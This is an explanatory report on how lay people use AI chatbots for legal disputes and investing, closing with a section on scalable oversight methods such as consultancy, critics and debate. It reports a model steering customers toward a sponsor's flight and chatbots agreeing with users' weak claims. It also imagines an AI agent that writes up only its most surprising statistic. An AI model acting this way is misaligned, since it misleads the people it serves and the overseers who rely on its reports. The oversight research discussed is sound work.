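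Telling a chatbot to be fair may not stop it from favoring a sponsor. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest but left the sponsorship in its instructions, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. Removing the sponsorship from the instructions would be safer than telling the model to ignore it.

The proposed rule would catch only the clearest cases. Real funds often differ in their holdings as well as their fees, so a bank can usually find a reason to prefer the expensive one. For such funds, an auditor could compare the chatbot's recommendations with and without the bank's instructions. A large shift towards the funds that pay the bank most would be strong evidence of steering, even if nobody could say which fund was right for each customer.

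## What happens when people take AI legal help to court

Lawsuits are a good way to see how useful AI help is, because experts examine the result. The opponent's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and a judge has to decide whether the claim is valid. When a chatbot gives bad medical or financial advice, an expert may never see it.

### Who asks chatbots about legal problems

The legal think tank JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 UK adults in December 2025 and January 2026 for the think tank's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among people aged 55 to 64.

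Seventy-seven of the users shared their chats, most of which concerned everyday problems such as faulty goods, tenancy deposits and dismissals. People asked about their rights, had the chatbot write or improve letters, and looked for reassurance. Some used it to deal with their own lawyers. One pasted in a lawyer's email and asked for it in "normal person language", and another asked about a solicitor who had checked a building's height on Google Maps. According to Law Gazette, someone else asked whether a solicitor could properly request mortgage funds without the client's consent.

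Questions like these are about judging the professional's work, which is the hardest part of the expert–lay information gap. Without a chatbot, a client might have to pay a second solicitor to find out whether the first had behaved normally. But she can't easily tell whether the chatbot is right about normal practice either, and JUSTICE didn't assess the replies. A wrong answer could lead her to make a pointless complaint, or reassure her when her solicitor has served her badly. She can at least show her solicitor the chatbot's answer and ask for an explanation, which costs little.

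The chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% versus 44.6%), but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a free advice charity, or a legal helpline. People who can't afford a solicitor have more reason to try something free, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots replace solicitors. Chatbot users were more likely to be male and employed than other people with disputes, so the help isn't going mainly to those with the fewest alternatives.

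### Willingness to act on AI legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) tested how willing people are to act on such advice. In three experiments, 288 people living in the UK read answers to 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, written either by lawyers or by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. People who didn't know the source rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, giving the AI an average of 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers 6.74. A second experiment found a smaller gap in the same direction (7.08 and 6.82). When people knew the source, there was no clear difference.

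In the third experiment, people tried to guess who had written each answer. Their AUC was 0.59, so they recognised AI advice slightly better than chance (0.5). The experiments didn't test whether people could recognise bad advice, which is a different skill. Schneiders and colleagues never assessed whether the answers were correct, so preferring GPT-4o may have been a mistake on some questions and sensible on others.

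Two of the published examples suggest that the correctness of the advice would have mattered. In one, the council had refused permission for a metal fence, and GPT-4o recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Someone who read only GPT-4o's answer would probably have given up the fence.

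In the other example, the question gave a garbled name for a traffic law. GPT-4o repeated the name and said the section was about obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably meant, and that its section 5 is about breaking traffic orders for particular roads. Each participant saw only one answer to each question, so nobody saw a conflicting answer that might have raised doubts.

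It is unclear why people preferred the AI's advice. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but a standard readability formula rated them harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may mistake complex language for quality. The lawyers' answers may also have been unusual, since only three lawyers took part, they were unpaid, and lawyers rarely advise clients in a single paragraph.

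### Whether people check before they act

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 first-person accounts of using AI legal advice in real disputes, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. In 17.3% of them, the writer described checking the advice independently, by asking another model, consulting a professional or looking up the law. Some made several models "argue with each other". In 19.6% of the discussions, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while their answers could still affect what happened next.

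Owens and colleagues conclude that people mostly act on AI legal advice without checking it, because it looks lawyer-like and reassuring. They can't establish this from posts, because someone may look up a statute and not mention it. As they acknowledge, the share of posts that don't mention checking is an upper limit on the share of people who didn't check. In the survey of chatbot users by Warren, Eser and colleagues, nearly 95% said they checked answers at least sometimes. The true share of people who check legal advice probably lies between the share of posts that mention checking and the survey figure, since people exaggerate their diligence in surveys and leave out dull steps when they tell stories.

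Asking strangers online is also a weaker check than it seems. Posts in forums about AI drew 38.4 replies on average, compared with 2.5 in legal forums. But only 11.3% of the replies in the AI forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 65.9% in the legal forums.

In 77% of the accounts, the AI had drafted a document, often a letter. Several writers said that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a letter that cited the relevant law. A letter like this can work even if its legal argument is poor, because the landlord may decide that the fee isn't worth the risk of being sued. The effect could fade as landlords learn that anyone can produce such a letter for free.

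Favourable outcomes seem less common against opponents with lawyers. Writers reported one in 50.0% of 18 disputes with an individual who had no lawyer, but in only 25.8% of 31 disputes with an individual who had one. With so few accounts, the difference could be chance, and people may post about successes more readily than failures. Court records avoid the second problem because they include failures that people might not post about.

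### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share began to climb after 2023 and reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before AI to 41,490 in 2025, while the number with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

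Nearly all of the increase came from people who were suing rather than being sued. It was also concentrated in types of cases where much of the work is writing the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Civil rights and consumer credit cases rose sharply, but patent cases, which need sustained expertise, did not. We would expect this pattern if AI had made complaints easier to write.

Shah and Levy checked the complaints themselves for AI writing by running a random sample of 200 from each year through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The share it flagged then grew every year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025, and reached 18.0% in early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, who were probably over-represented, so 18% isn't the share of self-represented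 people using AI. AI use may be even more common in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection.

None of this proves that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group without AI. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes that economic trouble can also push people into court, and that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But the recent rise is about 79% over the earlier average. Debt problems should also have produced more self-represented defendants,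 but their number fell. AI is the most plausible main cause, although nobody knows how many of these lawsuits would have happened without it.

### Why the outcomes hardly changed

If AI gave lay users much of what a lawyer provides, we might expect self-represented people to do better in court. The table shows the outcomes of their cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since late 2022 |
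|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy interpret this to mean that the quality of the cases changed little. The 180-day limit avoids a misleading comparison with all older cases, since the recent cases that have already ended are mostly quick ones. But the limit also leaves out long disputes, where AI might help more or less than it does in short ones.

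A stable mix of outcomes could also result from two opposite effects. Suppose 100 people a year used to sue without a lawyer, and 40 of them got something. AI raises that to 50 and brings in 100 new people with weaker cases, of whom 25 get something. The success rate falls from 40% to 37.5%, even though AI helped the original group and gave some of the newcomers a result they would never have had. The real figures fit just as well with AI having no effect on anyone's chances. To find out which is true, researchers would need to compare similar cases with and without AI help, ideally by offering the help at random.

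The extra activity falls on courts that can't easily expand. By mid-2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries (records of filings, orders and hearings) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The figure for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more self-represented cases, they produced about two and a half times as many entries per court as before. Some of the burden of easier drafting therefore falls on opponents, who have to answer the documents, and on other people waiting for a judge.

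### Complaints that look more legal

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se* (2026), compared complaints that seemed to be AI-written with others from the same period. The starting point was 12,842 complaints by self-represented people in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. A program scored each complaint on three features that tend to mark AI prose:

- sentences of similar length
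- a high density of words that AI systems overuse
- a varied vocabulary within short stretches of text

A complaint was flagged if it ranked high enough on these features together, at about the 75th percentile on average. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also passed this threshold, so the meaningful figure is the increase in the share flagged since then. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely and by 4.3 points among those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for AI prose.

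The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, leaving out those on standard forms. The second and third rows cover only the 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged cases that had ended.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
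| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed more of them and often did so sooner. The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, which means about three wins. (The win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they leave out dismissals and settlements.)

One explanation is that AI helps more with legal citations than with the facts a complaint most needs. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible. A worker who cites ten discrimination cases but doesn't say who treated her worse, when, or which coworkers were treated better hasn't met that test. A chatbot can add citations without knowing anything about her workplace, but the facts have to come from her, and lay users often leave out facts that matter. Lou and Shin (2026),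 in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that the people whose questions are most likely to lead a model into error are also the least able to notice the error.

Weaker cases may also be reaching court. Writing a complaint used to take so much effort that many people with doubtful claims gave up, and a lawyer would have told some of the others not to sue. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI removes the first obstacle and can encourage people to sue when a lawyer would have advised against it, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. One person in the JUSTICE survey asked a chatbot whether it agreed that they had a medical negligence claim. If a chatbot wrongly agrees, someone may pay a filing fee and spend months on a case that a lawyer would have quickly declined.

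Some of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. The share of flagged complaints rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, so flagged cases are newer on average, and many recent cases were still open. Suppose judges dismissed every weak case after six months and every strong one settled after eighteen. A year after filing, every case that had ended would be a dismissal, whether or not AI was involved. Cohen-Sasson warns that unfinished cases could distort the results. The distortion is probably greater for the flagged group. Comparing cases at a fixed time after filing, as Shah and Levy did, would help show how much of the 7.5-point gap remains.

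Imperfect detection adds more uncertainty. The detector will have flagged some people who write in an even, formal style without AI, and missed some who used AI for research or rewrote its text. If these errors are random, they would hide part of any real difference between the two groups. But if people who write formally also tend to bring different kinds of claims, the errors could create a difference that has nothing to do with AI. One way to find out is to check whether judges dismissed complaints written in this style more often than others before ChatGPT existed.

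The study shows that a complaint can have more features of legal work without doing any better in front of a judge, but it doesn't show that using AI harms a person's case.

### Invented citations

A filing with invented citations is the clearest example of a document that only looks like sound legal work. Language models can produce a plausible case name, court and date for a decision that doesn't exist. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes the best-known example, from 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

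The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. By the company's count, 885 of the US decisions (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an earlier count of 712 worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October.

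The database behind these totals covers decisions in which a court discussed AI use and found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Many of these decisions ended in a warning, and the database can't include inventions that nobody noticed, so the totals are neither a count of punishments nor an error rate. Lou and Shin cite an estimate that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one self-represented party, so self-represented people might make up a majority of the entries even if everyone were equally careful. The 59% therefore doesn't show that lay people are more careless than lawyers.

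The lawyers' share is more surprising, because lawyers know how to look up a case and have a professional duty to do so. US entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, even though models improved. More lawyers were using AI, and courts may have become more alert to it. But the entries also show that expertise doesn't protect people who don't check the AI's output.

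Lay users can do this check themselves. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, for comparing citations with real court records. Anyone who can copy a case name into a search box can find out whether the case exists, without understanding the law in it. Few other legal claims can be fully verified so easily.

A cited case can be real and still be misquoted or fail to support the argument. For one Israeli decision, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records a false quotation and a misrepresented precedent, and the judge denied the motion. A reader can catch a false quotation by searching the text of the decision, but to see that a real case doesn't support her argument, she has to understand what the court decided and why, and how her own facts differ. Hicks also warns of AI arguments that harm the person making them in ways that are hard to notice,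 and checking citations wouldn't reveal that harm. Errors can also occur outside the legal argument. One Reddit user in the study by Owens and colleagues nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because an AI had invented a court's address.

### What litigants can still gain

For many of these people, the alternative to AI was no help at all. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 report that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Nan Zhong, a software manager, told Law360 Pulse that he and his son used AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination after he had approached about 80 lawyers and organisations and none would take the cases. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the cases, and says AI also finds errors in his opponents' filings.

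Even if the success rate stays the same, more lawsuits can mean that more people get something. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter. We don't know what those settlements were worth or how many were deserved, since a defendant may pay a small sum just to end a weak case. But some probably went to people with good claims who couldn't have written a complaint before. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a court has value for people even when they lose.

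The poorest litigants may be gaining the least. People who can't afford the filing fee can ask the court to waive it, and the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as the number of cases grew. That fits the finding that chatbot users in the UK were more likely than others to have a job.

AI could also make self-represented people's documents easier to read. US judges and court clerks have long complained of filings that are hard to follow and bury the important facts, according to a survey that Lou and Shin describe. A chatbot can put events in order and cut repetition if asked, but it can also produce far too much text. Law360 Pulse reports that a federal judge, in dismissing one case, objected that a self-represented litigant had filed hundreds of pages for the court to sift through. None of these studies includes judges' views on whether AI has made complaints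 clearer, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

Using a chatbot to prepare for a lawyer avoids several of these problems. A client who arrives with a timeline, the relevant documents and a list of questions needs less of the lawyer's paid time, and the lawyer can correct what the chatbot got wrong. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then ended her case. He thinks a lawyer would have recovered something for her. If AI can do most of the drafting, a client who can afford only an hour with a lawyer may do best to use it before filing, to discuss whether she has a case and which facts would prove it.

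## Whether AI narrows the gap between novice and professional investors

A better complaint is worth less to someone suing alone if the other side's lawyer uses AI to write a better reply. Investing is competitive in a similar way. Anyone who buys a share buys it from somebody, and it matters which of the two knows more about the company. AI could therefore improve every investor's forecasts and still leave novices further behind, as in this invented example:

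| Correct forecasts out of 100 | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 52 | 56 |
| Professional | 60 | 70 |

Both get better, but the gap grows from 8 forecasts to 14.

### Who gains more from a summary

Companies discuss their results with investors in earnings calls, whose transcripts average about 7,000 words. In *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* (December 2024), Maximilian Muhn, Eric So and three colleagues tested whether AI summaries of these transcripts help some investors more than others. LeCompte describes the experiment in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote two summaries of each call, one for people with little financial knowledge and one for people with college-level knowledge and experience of investing in shares. Each participant received either the raw transcripts or one kind of summary, assigned at random, for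 two similar companies. The researchers planned to have 600 people in each of the three groups, according to the experiment's registration, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (Muhn, 2024).

Participants rated how likely each company's earnings were to fall or rise the next year, on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers converted each rating to a probability that earnings would rise by dividing it by ten and adding 0.5, so +3 became 0.8. A participant who answered +3 had an error of 0.2 if earnings rose and 0.8 if they fell. Someone who always answered 0 would have an error of 0.5.

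LeCompte reports that, compared with raw transcripts, summaries matched to the reader's level improved forecast accuracy by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for unsophisticated ones. If these figures are reductions in average error, the gap almost certainly widened. It could have narrowed only if the unsophisticated group's initial error was more than about 2.6 times the sophisticated group's. That is hard to believe, because the sophisticated participants were also amateurs and unlikely to be that much better at predicting earnings. The experiment therefore compares better- and worse-informed private investors, not novices and professionals.

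The two groups also read different texts. Novices may have gained less because they couldn't do as much with a summary, or because the simple version left out facts that would have improved their forecasts. In Puri and Veldkamp's formal model of the second possibility, in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Inequality*, companies that sell information profit most by matching its complexity to the customer, so less able customers get material that does less to improve their thinking. A novice might then be happy with her summary but learn less than she could have.

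MIT News, citing TechCrunch, reports that participants with summaries also earned higher returns than those without. But they were dividing a hypothetical $1,000 between two shares and cash, so they risked no money of their own. Another reason for caution is that three of the five researchers withdrew their earlier paper on ChatGPT summaries, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), in October 2025 after a co-author failed to replicate key results. That paper was about how share prices react to company reports. Its withdrawal doesn't show that anything is wrong with the experiment, but a replication by another team would be valuable.

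Workplace studies have often found the opposite. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) note in *Equalizer or amplifier?* that early research on generative AI found larger productivity gains for less-skilled workers. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes a trial with management consultants in which AI raised the quality of work by about 43% among those who started out weaker and 17% among the top half.

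One likely reason for the difference is that consultants could hand over more of their task to the AI. A weak consultant can submit text that the AI mostly wrote, but an investor reading a summary of an earnings call still has to make the forecast. If all the investors had copied a forecast from GPT-4o, the gap between them would have disappeared, but none of them would have become better at judging a company.

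### What investors do with these tools

Lichtinger also points out that everyone in the workplace trials did the same task, which isn't how people use AI when they can choose. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 private investors and found that 47% had used generative AI for investing. The most common uses included interpreting financial data and looking up financial terms. Investors with more financial education were more likely to use AI, and they used it on more kinds of documents and for harder tasks, such as calculations and comparisons between companies. Blankespoor and colleagues conclude that AI may widen the gap among private investors, but the survey didn't measure whether AI helped them.

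Investors seem to behave similarly on one of China's largest AI platforms. HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about shares. Users requested a summary in only 3.3% of them, so experiments that give people summaries test something investors rarely ask for. About 78% of the questions involved connecting pieces of information, for example to explain why something had happened. The most engaged users asked more analytical questions, while others tended to ask broad ones, such as which shares to watch.

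Users showed some signs of learning. When early answers mentioned a measure such as return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' stake), users were more likely to ask about it later. The chatbot may have taught them the term, or they may have been interested in it from the start and received answers that reflected that interest. The researchers say they can't tell whether anyone became a better investor.

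A summary can also prompt people to ask questions. In *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures*, Wong, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment on 1,105 Chinese companies that held online calls about their annual reports in April and May 2024. They chose 762 of the companies at random and added a link to a five-point AI summary of each one's report. Annual reports in China average about 200 pages. Investors asked an average of 19.86 questions at the calls with a summary and 14.27 at the others, a difference of 39%. Wong and colleagues estimate the effect at 46%.

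The companies whose summaries investors could see were chosen at random, so the summaries very probably caused the increase in questions. At these companies, about 57% of questions were about the summary's topics, compared with 50% at companies whose summaries investors never saw. By these averages, roughly four of the 5.6 extra questions were about something in the summary. The effect on topics was strongest among people who had asked nothing the year before. Managers also gave longer answers with more figures.

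This result is encouraging because asking a manager about a risk can yield information that the summary doesn't contain. But Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the questioners understood the answers or invested more wisely. The answers were also public, so a professional could read them and perhaps learn more from them than the questioners did.

Professional investors are also using AI. According to Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026), 54% of institutional investors in a survey called AI outputs an important part of their research, and 46% were more likely to skip earnings calls and read AI summaries. By contrast, *AI Automation and Effort Allocation* reports that hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional clients) joined more earnings calls after they automated the downloading of company filings, and that attendance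 was associated with higher returns. Small investors in the United States can't easily copy this because, as Wong and colleagues note, participants there can ask a question only if the managers call on them.

### What a bid-ask spread measures

Researchers can't test every investor's knowledge, so they look for signs of unequal knowledge in prices. The sign they use most often is the bid-ask spread, the difference between the price at which a market maker buys a share (the bid) and the slightly higher price at which it sells (the ask). A market maker is a firm that stands ready to trade a share at any time.

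Part of it exists because some customers know more than the market maker. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom explained this in a 1985 model, which *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) restates. Suppose a share is worth either £90 or £110, with equal chances, and 20% of traders know which. They buy if it is worth £110 and sell if it is worth £90, while everyone else buys or sells at random. When a buy order arrives, the chance that the share is worth £110 is therefore 60%, and its expected value is £102. When a sell order arrives, its expected value is £98. A market maker who charges exactly these prices breaks even, and the spread is £4. In general:

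spread = μ × Δ

Here μ is the fraction of traders who are informed and Δ is the difference between the high and low values. An uninformed buyer pays £102 for a share worth £100 on average, and the extra £2 goes to the informed traders.

A narrower spread means novices lose less on each trade, but it doesn't show that any of them understands more. Suppose a market has 20 informed traders and 80 uninformed ones, and another 100 uninformed traders join. The informed share falls to 10% and the spread to £2, although nobody has learned anything. If AI instead turns ten of the original 80 into informed traders, the spread rises to £6.

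Understanding can also narrow the spread. If AI makes a company's report clear to everybody at once, including the market maker, less uncertainty remains and Δ shrinks. Informed trading also moves prices towards the right value, which reduces Δ over time. So a change in the spread has several possible causes, some of them opposites. In the Chinese platform study, for example, spreads were wider when people asked more questions about a company. Some investors may have become better informed, or people may ask more when a company's prospects are unclear.

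### Private investors' trading since ChatGPT

UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, which AI wrote and university staff edited, describes a study that found less unequal information among investors after ChatGPT's release. Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh scored companies on how well an AI system could turn their filings into useful insight for a non-expert. After the release, trading costs and signs of informed trading fell at companies with high scores. The comparison assumes that if ChatGPT was the cause, the change should be largest where it had the most to explain. However, high-scoring companies have more detailed and complex filings, so anything else that affected such companies at about that time could produce the same pattern.

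Private investors' orders in these shares also became more lopsided, with more investors buying together or selling together. The researchers take this as a sign that people were drawing similar conclusions from the same filings. We would also expect this if thousands of people asked the same chatbot and did what it suggested.

*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study by Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou. They had ChatGPT rate how positive 19 years of earnings calls were, then checked whether investors traded in the direction of its ratings. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls and tend to be sophisticated, were already doing so before ChatGPT existed. Private investors began almost immediately after its release, and the match between their trades and the ratings nearly vanished during ChatGPT outages.

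The outages make this fairly strong evidence that private investors were using ChatGPT, since a general change in their habits wouldn't stop whenever OpenAI's servers failed. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses a careful version of this method, comparing trading in each share during an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. This comparison controls for differences between companies and times of day, but it can't entirely rule out that outages are more common on unusually busy days.

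But novices can trade in the same direction as professionals without knowing what professionals know. A novice who asks an AI whether a call is good news, and buys when the answer is yes, would produce the same pattern without reading the transcript. The short sellers' early match with the ratings also doesn't prove that they had AI, since they may just have read the calls well.

Professionals seem to rely on ChatGPT too. In a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, most of all for companies with fresh news and those with many short-term institutional investors. Trades also moved prices less, which suggests that fewer informed people were trading. This implies that ChatGPT normally increases informed trading, whereas Aghbabali and colleagues found less of it after ChatGPT's release.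 The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns changes over hours and the second over a much longer period, but together they make it hard to believe that AI has simply narrowed the gap between novice and professional investors.

### AI posts on two investment forums

Investors also read what other people write with AI. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025), Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues ran posts from June 2022 to December 2024 through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector that classified 98% of their test sample correctly. The posts came from Seeking Alpha, a subscription site where editors review every article and authors must disclose their holdings, and from WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky trades and memes, where nobody reviews posts in advance.

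On Seeking Alpha, authors were more likely to use AI when they covered a company for the first time in six months or when little other information was available. Spreads narrowed in the five days after AI-written articles. Very positive AI-written articles preceded gains of about 0.35% over the next week, which did not reverse later, and readers disagreed less in the comments.

On WallStreetBets, AI writing was 44% to 55% more common after heavy buying by private investors. The mood of an AI post predicted the mood of the comments below it, and trading and price swings increased over the following days. The odds of an extreme, lottery-like jump in a share's price rose by 44% over the next week.

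Hirshleifer and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to Seeking Alpha's editors and more experienced readers. That seems likely, although the use of AI in posts wasn't random. On WallStreetBets, AI posts tended to appear when people were already buying heavily, and a buying craze can cause wild price swings without AI. On Seeking Alpha, authors who used AI may have picked shares with more left to discover about them. The narrower spreads there also don't show whether readers understood the articles, since the market maker may have learned from them too.

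### Gains for hedge funds

The clearest evidence of profit from AI comes from professionals. Funds rarely disclose how they use AI, so Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred its use from their trades. They measured how much of a fund's quarterly trading they could explain with ordinary financial figures, then how much more they could explain by adding ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls. They took a larger improvement as a sign that the fund relied more on AI. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies were using generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024.

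They then compared how returns changed after ChatGPT's release at hedge fund companies that relied on it more and at those that relied on it less. Moving from the bottom quarter of reliance to the top quarter was associated with 2 to 4 percentage points more a year in abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what the risks taken would normally earn. Small or young hedge fund companies had no significant gains, and neither did other kinds of investment companies. Hedge fund companies that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained much more than the rest.

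This measure has the same weakness as the one for private investors, because a fund whose analysts read calls the way ChatGPT does will look like an AI user whether or not it uses AI. But that would not easily explain the sharp rise from 2022, and a survey of fund managers gave similar results. If the estimate is roughly right, even professionals gained very unequally from access to the same cheap tool. Before costs, all investors together earn the market's return, so when some funds beat the market, other investors must fall behind it. Sheng and colleagues' results don't show whether those investors were novices or rival funds.

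Spreads at first widened when hedge funds adopted AI, as the Glosten–Milgrom model would predict, but prices also came to reflect information faster. Faster pricing can help people who know nothing about a company, because they are more likely to pay a fair price for its shares. Huang and You (2026) found a more mixed effect for mutual funds, which pool ordinary investors' savings. When these funds adopted AI, prices became more informative about companies' near-term earnings but less informative about their long-term prospects, which matter more to someone saving for retirement.

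Better information technology may also lead novices to move from risky assets to safer ones, which usually earn less. In a formal model by Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, in *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality*, this shift by less sophisticated investors is one reason the technology widens inequality in investment income. Chatbots might counter the shift, since in the experiment by Damm, Bauer and colleagues, people with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market.

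However, a novice can own shares without trying to outguess hedge funds. If she buys a cheap index fund and keeps it for decades, she trades so rarely that she loses little to better-informed people. Her main task is to choose a fund with low fees. Honest chatbot advice helped people considerably with this in the fund-choice experiment, and she loses nothing if a professional gets better at it too.

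## How non-experts could supervise an AI that knows more than they do

Much of the work of training AI systems is judging answers, so the people who do it can't avoid judging the way an investor who can't judge companies can, by buying an index fund. When they can't tell which answer is right, they give higher ratings to the one that looks right, so training can make wrong answers more convincing.

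People face the same problem when they use the finished model. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole social science project. It might calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people and write up only the most surprising one. A reader of the paper would be no more likely to notice this than the knee patient is to spot a bad recommendation in her surgeon's letter.

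Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that people will use the model only as a tool and end up fully understanding why an answer is correct. They could then verify the answer themselves, whereas patients and clients who use chatbots today mostly defer to the chatbot.

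### What each method asks of the person

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a person can still do. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block. They can't show a robot how to do a backflip, but they can see whether it has done one. With harder tasks, they may not see what is wrong with an answer until somebody points it out, and that objection may itself be flawed.

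In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and the person may be able to question it. In some experiments, researchers assign the answer and make it wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the system chooses its own answer. A patient who asks a chatbot about her scan is using a kind of open consultancy. She has to find any mistake herself, with help only from the system that made it.

A second AI can act as a critic, looking for flaws in the first AI's answer, so that the person only has to decide whether those flaws are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as the judges. Compared with open consultancy, adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points while its hit rate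 stayed about the same. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a critic probably won't help someone who trusts its objections without checking them.

In a debate, two AI systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes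 only two weeks. The traveller doesn't need to know everything about both places, but she has to be patient, because each new statement could change her mind.

A short debate can settle a very large question, as a counting problem shows. Suppose a system gives the number of primes below a billion, along with the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and an opposing system picks that half. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 halvings, the two systems disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and test that one number.

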